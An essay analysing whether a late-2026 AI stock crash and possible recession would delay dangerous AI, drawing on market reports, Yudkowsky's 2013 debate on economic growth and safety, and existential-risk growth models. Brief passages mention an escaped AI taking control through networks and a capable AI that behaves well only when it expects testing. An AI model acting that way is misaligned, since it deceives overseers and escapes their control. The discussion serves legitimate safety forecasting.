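A recession could even make it easier for some AI companies to borrow. In early December 2026, investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates again. Reuters' *Stocks start December higher as dollar eases, Fed and AI in focus* quoted a UBS strategist who thought strong employment figures would probably hurt share prices by putting more pressure on the Fed to raise rates. Weak figures would normally reduce that pressure. Lower rates would help a company like Microsoft, which lenders trust, far more than one that might go bankrupt.

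### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

AI shares had crashed by late November 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October. Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% by 20 November, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). On 25 November an index of chipmakers was more than 43% below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Prices recovered a little at the end of the month, but Nvidia's shares fell another 7.36% on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

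The shares fell while the wider economy remained resilient. NHPR attributed the fall to the first rise in US interest rates in more than three years, the election of Democrats who had promised to slow the building of data centres, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Derek Halpenny, an analyst at the bank MUFG, thought the leadership crisis was a minor factor. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), he blamed higher interest rates, which were undermining confidence in the borrowing behind the AI expansion. Investment in AI could therefore fall without an economic contraction.

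It is less clear that the fall in share prices reduced chip purchases. In November, Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for 2027 after reporting runaway demand. On 1 December its finance chief repeated that she saw no sign of a peak in AI capital spending, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Rally, Nvidia Rises as Markets Feel for a Bottom*. Nvidia has an interest in sounding confident because it sells the chips, but its customers had said much the same. Portfolio's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026) reported that Google's owner, Alphabet, and Amazon both expected to spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026. Bank of America's estimate for the big cloud companies was as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Those plans and estimates date from before the worst of the sell-off, and the companies can change their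 plans.

### Who would run out of money

The most exposed companies are the "neoclouds", which rent out AI computing capacity and borrow heavily to build it. CNA reported that bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, yielded almost 18% on 25 November. New lenders would probably want a similar return, and few data centres could earn enough to pay it.

Some of the leading AI developers also depend on outside money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown to $17 billion, but its computing costs were $17.5 billion, excluding staff pay. Portfolio put Anthropic's future commitments for computing and infrastructure at nearly $900 billion. The company had just sold shares to the public at $83 each, but by 25 November they had traded below $74, which would make the next sale harder. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to a *Financial Times* report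 that Reuters summarised on 1 December.

These companies' finances also depend on one another. Nvidia owns shares in several of the customers that buy its chips, and lends them money. NHPR described the fear that trouble at one or two companies could set off a chain reaction. If that happened, spending could fall by much more than 30%, and the companies training some of the most capable models would be among those cutting back.

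The big cloud companies could keep going for longer, though they have less spare cash than many people assume. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on capital investment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), on the Turkish investment site Hisse.net. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. They still have reserves and can borrow, but Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back their own shares, so they have used up one of the easiest ways to save money in a slump. Microsoft is in a stronger position than the others. In the third quarter it had $18.6 billion left after capital spending, while Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации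 из-за ИИ*.

A company that can afford to keep building may also choose to build less if its managers see AI spending hurt share prices. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explained this as investors separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Alphabet then lost 13% of its value in one day after reporting its autumn results, partly because of its spending.

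Governments depend least on investors to fund AI. Kiplinger, citing Semafor, reported that President Trump was having "serious" talks about the US government taking a stake in Nvidia, although the White House had not yet raised the plan with the company. A government that considers AI a matter of national security could keep paying for chips and researchers through a depression, much as the United States paid for the atomic bomb.

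After a crash, big cloud companies and governments would probably control more of AI development. The crash would slow the field, but by less than the failure of a famous developer might suggest. Google develops its own models, and anyone who bought a failing competitor would get that company's models and could hire many of its staff.

### Chips that companies already own

A crash would also take time to affect the supply of computing power. A reader of Benjamin Todd's article on a possible crash in AI shares argued that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of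 the coming growth in computing power, so the effects of a cut might not appear for a couple of years. By then, he said, new advances might have brought investors back.

The reader had feared that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other, but now thought this less likely. When Todd first wrote the article, he found it plausible that share prices could crash without much effect on investment, because the big cloud companies' income does not depend much on the business cycle. He conceded that this had become less plausible, since companies were paying for more of their chips with debt.

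Analysts following the sell-off expected a similar lag. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?* said the American election results might have little effect on data centres already under construction but could slow expansion in later years. In Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States expected to add in 2028. If all of that capacity were lost for one year, and progress were proportional to new capacity, the delay would be less than four months. Local opposition and new rules would cause most of that delay.

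Companies that already own data centres might even gain, because their existing capacity would become more valuable if nobody else could build. NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* quoted Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, who still liked the big cloud companies for this reason.

### Hardware overhang

People who buy fewer chips can still find better ways to use the ones they have. In the 2001 thread about keeping AI at bay, Leitl argued that AI might arrive abruptly because software lagged behind hardware. The world was filling up with powerful, well-connected computers that ran "buggy, bloated" code, and he thought molecular electronics and optical networks would make the waste worse. He expected someone to eventually find a method, modelled on Darwinian evolution, that used this hardware far better. If that person bred an AI with it and released the AI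 into the network, deliberately or by accident, Leitl thought people would very soon lose control.

What he described is now called hardware overhang, where computing power exists that nobody yet uses well, so better software could bring a sudden jump in AI capability.

Sandberg agreed that a gap existed between hardware and software, but he saw no reason for it to keep growing until one great leap. Programmers put up with slow programs because more hardware was cheaper than better code. He wrote that if nanotechnology came a little late, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would slow for a while, creating a big economic incentive to use existing hardware better.

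A downturn that cut chip purchases while algorithm research continued would have much the same effect as Sandberg's pause. It would make Leitl's sudden jump less likely, because software would have time to catch up with hardware. But companies would make up for some of the missing chips with better algorithms, so the delay would be shorter than the fall in purchases suggests.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had multiplied the value of a given amount of computing power by about 3.5 each year, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 37. At a steady 3.5, two years without any new chips would still leave developers with the equivalent of twelve times as much computing power. The true gain would be smaller, since researchers need chips to test ideas and would run fewer experiments than planned. In the main version of the Whitfill model, algorithmic progress would gradually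 fade. It would continue for longer if people or AI systems can find better algorithms mostly by thinking.

When the money returned, companies would buy new chips and run their improved algorithms on them. Capabilities could then grow faster than before the slump. The downturn might still delay dangerous AI by several months in total, but people could have less time during the dangerous final period to notice a problem and react.

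A slump could also create an overhang more directly. If customers bought fewer AI services, some chips would sit idle, and their owners could use them for research. A bankrupt neocloud's creditors would rather rent out its chips cheaply than leave them switched off. After the dot-com bust, failed telecommunications companies left behind a lot of fibre-optic cable, which later internet companies used at low cost. Chips go out of date much faster than cable, so many would still be worth using after a slump of one or two years, but few after five or six.

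### Recessions and the long trend

Some futurists have thought that ordinary downturns make little difference. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his charts of exponential progress in computing, argued in the early 2000s that recessions, and even the Great Depression, were only minor, temporary departures from the underlying trend. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, looked at humanity's progress over tens of thousands of years and remarked that even the Black Death makes "barely a nick" in it.

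Vinge's chart plots technology against population and leaves out time, so it could not have shown a delay. A century in which neither changed would appear as a single point. Kurzweil's charts include time, but they cover so many decades that a delay of seven months would be almost invisible. Such a delay may not matter to someone asking whether powerful AI will ever arrive, but it could matter a great deal to someone preparing for it.

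The trend also depends on people continuing to pay for it. In the same talk, Vinge imagined how it might stop. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, customers see no point in buying faster computers that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers put less effort into improving them. Moore's law then fails before reaching any physical limit. In this scenario, people are disappointed with the technology, which would last longer than a shortage of money. If investors in 2026 were right to doubt that AI would ever repay its costs, spending could stay low for many years, whereas investors who were only short of cash would probably return soon.

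A short delay matters more when the danger is close. Adding 0.6 years to a wait of three years gives people 20% more time, compared with 2% for a wait of thirty years. But the closest systems are also the hardest to delay with a downturn, because their developers have already bought most of the chips they need. By Todd's estimate of the lag, a crash today might do little to delay a system less than two years away. A developer could still run out of money for salaries and electricity, as Webmind did, but a nearly finished system would be worth a lot to a competitor with cash.

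## Whether slower growth helps safety work catch up

A delay lowers the risk only if it leaves people better prepared than they would have been without it. In the 2001 argument about keeping AI at bay, Yudkowsky told Leitl that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain in detail why that would help. Twelve years later, Yudkowsky (2013) offered his own explanation in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, arguing that a slower economy probably gives safety work a better chance of finishing in time. FAI stands for Friendly AI, and the "Earths" are alternative histories with faster or slower growth.

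The conclusion bothered him. He had grown up assuming that growth was good, and he had ideas for speeding it up, such as replacing a country's cars with self-driving electric ones. He had considered publishing them as "The Nice Things We Can't Have", but now he hesitated because they might leave everyone worse off if somebody acted on them.

### Why safety work might need years more than money

Yudkowsky expected the future to depend mostly on whether people built a safe AI before somebody built an unsafe one. He thought they would most likely fail because they lacked a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could rewrite itself repeatedly and still keep its original goals. Giving it the right goals was another problem.

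He thought such a theory would depend on insights that build on one another, so it would need serial time, meaning calendar time that adding researchers doesn't shorten. Ten mathematicians cannot prove ten results at once if each proof uses the result before it. He thought the developers of an unsafe AI, by contrast, could cobble it together from many pieces, with different teams working at the same time, and he expected them to gain more from raw computing power. On this view, the extra workers and computers that a fast-growing economy supplies would speed up unsafe AI more than the safety theory.

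He knew that growth would also give donors more money for safety work, produce more geniuses, and perhaps speed up the development of technology for making people smarter. But the rest of the AI field would get the same benefits and, he thought, could make better use of them.

In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky said he was asking whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help growth, not proposing that anyone slow the world economy. He thought slowing it would probably have a very small effect and that many of the methods were risky. When a commenter, Mitchell Porter, asked whether dumber politicians would improve the odds too, Yudkowsky replied that they would if their stupidity slowed growth, or better still cut science funding, and changed nothing else that mattered. But he worried that dumber politicians could make things worse in ways he had not imagined.

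### A toy race

Yudkowsky asked readers to compare an Earth whose economy grows by 4% a year with one that grows by 1%. Output doubles in about 18 years at 4% and in about 70 years at 1%. The gap between the two builds up slowly, so the logic is easier to see if we imagine cutting the economy in half.

Suppose an unsafe AI takes 100 units of effort to build and the world puts in 10 a year, while safety work takes 15 years because its steps must be done in sequence. The unsafe AI arrives after ten years, five years before the safety work is finished. In an economy half the size, effort on AI might drop to 5 units a year. The unsafe AI would then take twenty years, and the safety work would be finished five years before it arrived.

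Now suppose people can divide up safety work as easily as any other work. The safety work needs 60 units of effort and gets 4 a year, so it again takes 15 years, but now a smaller economy slows it down too.

| | Unsafe AI arrives | Safety work finishes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial safety work, full economy | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years late |
| Serial safety work, half the economy | year 20 | year 15 | 5 years early |
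| Divisible safety work, full economy | year 10 | year 15 | 5 years late |
| Divisible safety work, half the economy | year 20 | year 30 | 10 years late |

The commenter mwengler made the second objection, that a slowdown only postpones the result if it leaves the proportions of work unchanged. Yudkowsky seemed to assume that everybody except him would slow down.

Real safety work probably falls somewhere in between. In the half-sized economy, it can still finish first if its pace drops by less than a quarter. If its pace drops by more than 40%, it ends up further behind than it would have been in the full economy. So we need to know whether AI work or safety work depends more on the economy. A commenter writing as owencb thought it might well be safety work. He reasoned that AI makes money fairly soon, whereas safety work is a luxury in the short term, and prosperous societies tend to spend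 proportionally more on luxuries. He wanted more investigation before relying on this.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 suggests that he had a point. The charity, which funded AI safety work among other things, failed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX just as the AI boom was beginning. One case proves little, and FTX failed because of fraud, but it shows that safety work can lose funding while AI companies are gaining it.

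The economy's size may also be a poor guide to how much AI research gets done. The commenter Kawoomba pointed out that research is such a small part of world output that almost anything else could outweigh the effect of growth. For example, a cold war between China and the United States would slow both economies while speeding up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen.

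### How much time a lower growth rate buys

The toy race also exaggerates what slower growth could do, since even the Great Depression cut American output by less than a third. Suppose instead that effort on AI starts at 10 units a year and grows with the economy. The 100 units would then take 8.6 years at 4% growth and 9.6 years at 1%, so safety work that needs 15 serial years would be unfinished in both cases. The growth rate matters much more when the danger is further off. An AI that needed 1,000 units would take 41 years at 4% and about 70 at 1%.

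Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world in which unsafe AI was due in 2055 instead of 2035. He did not derive these dates from growth rates, and ordinary differences in growth would not produce such a long delay. If 4% growth from 2013 onwards would have led to unsafe AI in 2035, and effort on AI grew at the same rate as the economy, then 1% growth would have delayed it only until about 2043, and zero growth until 2047.

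A recession would help even less. If it delayed AI by seven months, safety work would be ready in time only if that work would otherwise have been less than seven months late. Someone who thought the work was equally likely to be late by any amount from zero to twenty years should put the chance of that at about 3%. Even that chance matters if the alternative is extinction, but the estimate assumes that the recession does not slow safety work at all.

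### Whether growth gives researchers more time or less

Katja Grace, who later helped to found the forecasting group AI Impacts, accepted the rest of the argument for the sake of discussion but thought Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do a sequence of work that would otherwise have passed through several people, each of whom would first have had to learn what the last one knew. That should help research that is hard to divide among people.

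Grace's examples were robotic cars and better lids for coffee cups, which leave people more hours for other things. A theory that needs 30,000 hours of one person's thought takes 20 years at 1,500 hours a year. If machines take over enough chores to free another 300 hours a year, it takes less than 17 years. On this view, growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because people can do more before any given date.

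If Grace is right, safety work does not need a fixed number of years, and the serial race in the table becomes much more like the divisible one. Her argument depends on whether growth speeds up thinking itself. Growth clearly helps researchers find papers, run calculations and avoid housework, but it is less obvious that an hour spent stuck on a proof produces more in a rich country than in a slightly poorer one. Grace allowed that growth might speed up other activities without helping people think and prepare faster, but she did not find this obvious.

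Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood Paul Christiano's views, Christiano would disagree with Grace. Christiano was then a young computer scientist and later led safety work at OpenAI. Another commenter, Paul Crowley, said he had talked to both of them the day before and that Christiano had seemed to find the argument strong. Yudkowsky then wondered whether he and Christiano were "wildly at skew angles".

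Christiano thought that growth does not change how many people work on AI at any one time, so it makes little difference if the problem is too many people working at once. But growth also means that each person does a larger share of the whole project, which helps if the problem is dividing a line of thought among too many minds. To reach his conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to care several times more about the first problem than the second.

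### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's odds

Christiano's larger objection was that the argument depended on too many claims, and that the effect would be tiny even if they were all true. He listed five of them, gave none more than a 50% chance, and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied with his own estimates.

| What the argument needs, according to Christiano | Yudkowsky's reply |
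| --- | --- |
| Whether AI is friendly matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 in favour |
| AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not needed |
| Safety depends mainly on a theory of stable goals, and the main difficulty of that theory is its serial depth | Between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour, taken together |
| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how far AI work runs in parallel | 10 to 1 or better that a richer planet has more AI researchers |

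The third row combines two of Christiano's claims because Yudkowsky thought listing them separately made the argument look weaker than it was. Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives the argument a roughly 50% to 65% chance of holding. He did not multiply them himself, and he doubted that long lists of conditions were a good way to judge an argument. He argued that anyone could make the Moon landing look impossible by breaking one route to it into many steps and ignoring every other route. Christiano replied that this was not a fallacy when somebody really was relying on one particular route.

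They also disagreed about how much the size of the effect mattered. Christiano guessed that, if the whole story were true, a 1% rise in productivity lasting one year would make the future 0.002% worse. Multiplying by the 1% chance that it was true reduced the expected harm to 0.00002%. He thought growth's other effects, such as on the risk of war, would be far larger. Yudkowsky wanted to know only whether growth was good or bad on balance. He asked for at least one concrete account of how the supposed benefits would make AI go better, and found Christiano's answers too vague.

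Much of this depended on an older disagreement about "foom", their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that one project leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Christiano gave a very fast version a small probability, and expected better education and public debate to help even then, for instance by persuading someone to delay running a dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that people would face that decision at a given level of scientific development, and that growth would only make them reach it sooner. He asked whether the world would be better or worse placed if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and admitted that this was a subtle question.

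One of Christiano's points is weaker now than when he made it. He asked whether the main effect of economic progress in 1600 or 1800 was on how AI researchers divided their work. It plainly was not, and while AI was far away, the indirect effects of growth seemed likely to matter most. In 2026, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so the direct effects are much harder to dismiss.

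### Time for something to change

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular participant in these debates, made an argument for slower growth that does not depend on serial time. Suppose that unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safety work needs 2,000 and gets 1. With no economic growth, unsafe AI is 100 years away. If the economy and both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it is about 35 years away. In both cases, only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work are done by the time unsafe AI arrives. But a stagnant economy leaves an extra 65 years in which something could change the proportions.

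Yudkowsky's candidate was the overlapping movements devoted to rationality and effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), which produced most safety work and were growing faster than the economy. If their growth raised safety work by 10% a year whatever the economy did, the work would finish in about 56 years. That is well before unsafe AI arrives in the stagnant economy, but about twenty years after it arrives in the growing one.

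The commenter owencb called this perhaps the strongest single argument that growth was currently bad. He added that the argument depends on how much economic growth speeds up the movement's own growth. If the 5% economic growth also raised the growth of safety work from 10% to 15%, safety work would be only about five years late. He expected some effect of this kind, probably less than one for one, but did not know how to measure it.

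By 2026, though, AI spending was close to doubling every year, so safety work could grow much faster than the economy and still fall behind.

Dai also doubted that Yudkowsky had picked the right bottleneck. He thought giving an AI the right goals was the harder problem because it was more philosophical, and the world had plenty of technical talent to recruit but little philosophical talent. By the end of the debate, Dai was less sure that slower growth was good. Yudkowsky wrote that the debate had made him question that conclusion too, though he had not yet rejected it.

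### Safety work as people do it now

The safety work that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013 was mostly mathematics. It required little money beyond salaries, so a recession might not have interrupted it much. Much safety work now consists of experiments on trained AI systems. Researchers try to provoke a model into lying or breaking its rules, change its training and test it again, or look inside it for signs of what it is computing. They need capable models and often large computing budgets.

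This kind of safety work is much easier to divide. Fifty teams can each test a different model, or a different weakness in the same one. AI systems write many of the tests and grade many of the answers, so more computing power can produce more safety work. The premise that unsafe AI gains from computing power has held up very well, but safety work now gains from it too, so a shortage of chips would slow both.

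Some safety experiments also can't start until the models they study exist. Suppose that in the toy race, safety work consists of five years of experiments on systems almost as capable as the dangerous one, and that those systems exist once the world has put in 80 of the 100 units of effort. In the full economy, they appear in year 8 and the dangerous AI in year 10, so researchers have two of the five years they need. In the half-sized economy, researchers have four years, from year 16 to year 20, which is still one year too few.

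That gain comes entirely from the last stretch. If the economy recovers in year 16, effort returns to 10 units a year and researchers have two years, the same as without the slump. If companies rush to catch up and put in 15 units a year, researchers have only sixteen months. A slump that ends too early therefore doesn't help work of this kind, and it does harm if a boom follows.

Parts of AI development may also be hard to divide. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers hypothetical cases in which AI systems have taken over research and development in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If these systems can divide the work without limit, technological growth explodes. A soft limit slows the explosion, and a hard limit prevents it. Epoch AI also notes that automated researchers could speed things up in other ways, for instance by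 becoming more intelligent much faster than people can. If AI research runs into limits on dividing the work, adding or removing money changes when dangerous systems arrive by less than Yudkowsky assumed.

In 2013 a commenter called jimrandomh made a similar point about chips. He thought chip research already had about as much money as it could use, so he was more confident that serial time (the time needed for steps that must happen in sequence) limited chip research than that it limited safety work. A slower economy would therefore do little to hold back progress in chips. Yudkowsky replied that other things still affected the race even if chips improved on schedule. In another reply he wrote that slower progress in computing was much more clearly good news than slower economic growth. He had felt real relief when he realised that individual processors were no longer getting faster at the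 old rate.

### What still looks serial

Some safety problems probably need one long line of thought. For example, nobody has a convincing general account of how to tell whether an AI more capable than its examiners is safe or only behaves well when it expects a test. Experiments supply clues, but somebody has to work out what would count as an answer, and ten times as many people may not do that ten times faster. Newcomers with strong ideas often start their own lines of research instead of finishing somebody else's. The extra people still help, because starting many lines at once makes it more likely that one of them succeeds.

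Researchers can easily overestimate how serial their own work is. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Vaniver suggested that researchers ask whether they would rather have two copies of themselves for six months or one for a year, and then whether their answer changes when they imagine somebody in another field. Owencb added that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks serial, and had let mathematicians explore new areas quickly.

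Secrecy can make safety work harder to divide among researchers. Asked how to make it easier, Yudkowsky imagined a trustworthy government running a secret project in which thousands of researchers could share ideas without giving them to people building unsafe AI. He thought this was politically impossible, and did not claim that it would remove the need for time for work that must be done in sequence. But part of the delay he feared came from keeping ideas within a small group, and a slower economy would not change that.

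Other preparation takes time for more ordinary reasons. An AI system has to be in use for two years before anyone can see how it behaves over that period. A doctorate takes about five years, and inspectors need experience before anyone should rely on their judgement. James Miller gave another example in 2013. If parents began to have genetically engineered children of very high intelligence, those children would need another fifteen years or so to grow up and start work on AI, however fast the economy was growing. Yudkowsky at first asked whether they would choose safety work, then decided that smarter researchers would probably help safety more than they helped unsafe AI.

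A delay would help with all of these if people kept doing them during it. A recession doesn't stop children from growing up, but it may lead a laboratory to stop hiring doctoral students, and a two-year study of an AI system ends early if the company running the system goes bankrupt.

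## What models of growth and catastrophe imply

Delaying AI gives people more time to prepare for it, but it also means more years of living with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and anything else that could destroy them. Several economists have tried to weigh the benefit against the added risk. The best-known result favours faster growth, but it depends on assumptions that fit AI rather badly.

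### Bringing everything forward at once

A year after his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano questioned the common view that speeding up progress must be very valuable because progress has already improved life so much (*On progress and prosperity*, 2014). If growth speeds up everything, people invent dangerous technologies sooner but also find the remedies sooner. They go through the same events at earlier dates, with the same chance of survival. This argument weakens the case for slowing growth as much as the case for speeding it up.

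In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined moving every kind of progress forward by one year, including moral and political progress. If humanity will end on a date that progress does not affect, perhaps because of an asteroid, people skip a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the much higher standard of the final years. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, they skip a year and gain nothing. Ord did not claim to know which is more likely, but he pointed out that if the final years were ten times as good as the present, a 10% chance of a fixed end date would be enough to make the advance worthwhile on average.

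The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms "state risk" and "transition risk" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates with every year spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year that nuclear missiles stay on alert is another chance for a war to start. A transition risk arises once, when people pass from one condition to another, however long they take. The first use of an AI able to overpower humanity might be a transition risk.

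Christiano's argument works for transition risks whose size depends only on how far technology has advanced. It fails for state risks, which faster growth reduces, because people who pass through a dangerous period twice as fast face it for half as long. It also fails when preparation does not speed up with growth, as in the serial-time argument, because faster growth then increases the risk.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a mathematical example in which protective tools and policies improve over time at a rate that economic growth does not affect. The yearly risk of catastrophe equals the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with, say, the square root of time, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If growth speeds up so that technology rises with time to the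 power 1.5, the risk still falls every year, but so slowly that a catastrophe is eventually certain.

### Fifty years or a hundred

Suppose that some background danger has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year. It lasts until a single transition, such as the arrival of very powerful AI, which either destroys humanity or ends the background danger for good. If people wait T years and the transition then carries a risk p, their chance of surviving both is

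0.999^T × (1 − p)

The first factor is 0.951 after 50 years and 0.905 after 100.

Someone who puts the transition risk after a 50-year wait at 5% gets an overall chance of survival of 0.951 × 0.95, or 90.4%. Waiting 100 years is better only if it raises that chance. The chance of surviving the longer wait itself is 90.5%, so the transition risk would have to fall to about 0.1%. For someone who starts at 30%, the overall chance of survival with a 50-year wait is 0.951 × 0.7, or 66.6%. Dividing that by 0.905 gives 0.736, so the transition risk only has to fall below about 26%.

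| Transition risk after 50 years | Risk after 100 years at which waiting breaks even | Longest extra wait that could ever pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.13% | 51 years |
| 10% | 5.4% | 105 years |
| 30% | 26.4% | 356 years |

The last column assumes that the extra time removes the transition risk completely.

In the table, the additional 50 years reduce each person's chance of survival by about 5% of its original value. To make up for this, preparation must remove more than 97% of the transition risk for someone who puts that risk at 5%, but only about 12% for someone who puts it at 30%. Two people can therefore agree about economics and still disagree about growth because one thinks AI is much more dangerous.

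They may also disagree about the background danger. The figure of 0.1% a year, which the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change, is closer to an assumption than a measurement. At 0.01% a year, the longer wait is worthwhile if it lowers a 5% transition risk to 4.5% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the history of natural catastrophes and how long mammal species survive, that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year. The case for hurrying therefore depends on man-made dangers such as nuclear war.

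The argument against waiting also depends on the transition to powerful AI ending other dangers, such as nuclear war. If nuclear war would be just as likely after powerful AI arrives, people face that risk whether AI comes early or late. Waiting then has no downside in this calculation, so any reduction in the transition risk is worth waiting for.

A recession changes much less. A seven-month delay removes about 0.06% of the chance of survival, and it makes up for this if it lowers a 5% transition risk to 4.94%, or a 30% risk to 29.96%. Anyone who expects a year of preparation to reduce the danger from AI by more than a tenth of a percentage point should prefer the delay, provided that the recession does not interrupt the preparation or increase the background danger.

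### When wealth buys safety

In the example, the background danger stays the same every year and nobody can pay to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it depend on technology and on how much a society spends on safety. Their formula for the hazard rate, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year, is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by going without profitable but dangerous products. The constant k sets the scale.

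New technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, because α is greater than zero. But β is greater than α, so a society can more than offset this danger by putting all its new wealth into safety. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, then x halves. The doubling of technology doubles the hazard, but the halving of x divides it by four, so the hazard falls to half its old level.

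Richer people have more reason to choose safety, since an extra dollar is worth less to them and they have more to lose. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At γ = 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner took as a central estimate, doubling someone's consumption makes a further dollar worth only about 35% as much to them. A society therefore accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive while it is poor, then gives up more and more consumption to control them as it gets richer. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists use a similar curve to describe pollution, which grows with early industry and shrinks once people can afford to clean it up.

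This works only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise consumption stays so attractive that the hazard never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

Their illustration starts in about 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and assumes that technology grows by 2% a year. In this illustration, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

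The leap helps because the total danger is the sum, over all levels of technology, of each level's hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, and faster growth shortens that time. If trend growth fell permanently from 2% to 1%, people would spend twice as long at every level. The total danger would at least double, cutting the chance of survival from 65% to 42% or less. It could more than double because people who expect a poorer future have less reason to make sacrifices for it today. With no growth at all, the hazard would stay at about 0.1% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe would reach 50% in about 700 years.

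A temporary contraction has a tiny effect in this model, and the direction depends on whether it delays later inventions or lowers the existing level of technology. Delay is more likely, because people do not forget their inventions in a recession. A seven-month delay adds seven months of exposure, which lowers the chance of survival by about 0.04 percentage points. If the level of technology were instead 3% lower for one year and then returned to its old path, the hazard would fall from 0.1% to 0.097% for that year. Once safety spending has begun, the same dip in technology would raise the hazard slightly.

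The model covers growth that speeds up or slows down all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that delaying a particular dangerous technology, or speeding up vaccines, might do more good than changing the pace of everything. They also say their results are not an argument against strict regulation, since growth makes people safer largely by bringing such regulation sooner.

Their assumption of good policy is harder to accept. In the main version of the model, a planner spends the right amount on safety at every moment. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this figure leaves out a lot, including the cost of regulation and of safety spending that also serves other aims. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from the best available,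 and they concede that bad enough policy could reverse the result.

Rivalry between countries could cause a failure of that kind. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that a country may build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, even if its people already consume a lot. Two rich rivals might therefore be no safer than two poor ones. I think this is the weakest point in the argument from wealth, because competition between companies and countries is also a main reason to worry about AI.

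The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to the first version of the model, Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020). According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, that version assumed that consumption drives existential risk, when new technology is the more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their newer model withstands the criticism. In the new formula, technology raises the hazard directly, but the hazard still falls only if rich societies are willing and able to buy safety.

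### Danger from the change itself

So far, the hazard depends on which technologies exist. If the danger comes from developing them, speed itself may matter, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner added another factor to the formula:

δ = k × A^α × (yearly rise in A)^ζ × x^β

Suppose people go through the same series of inventions twice as fast. At ζ = 1, the hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk stays the same, as in Christiano's argument. At ζ = 2, the hazard quadruples over half the time, so the total risk doubles. At ζ = 0.5, the total risk falls by about 30%.

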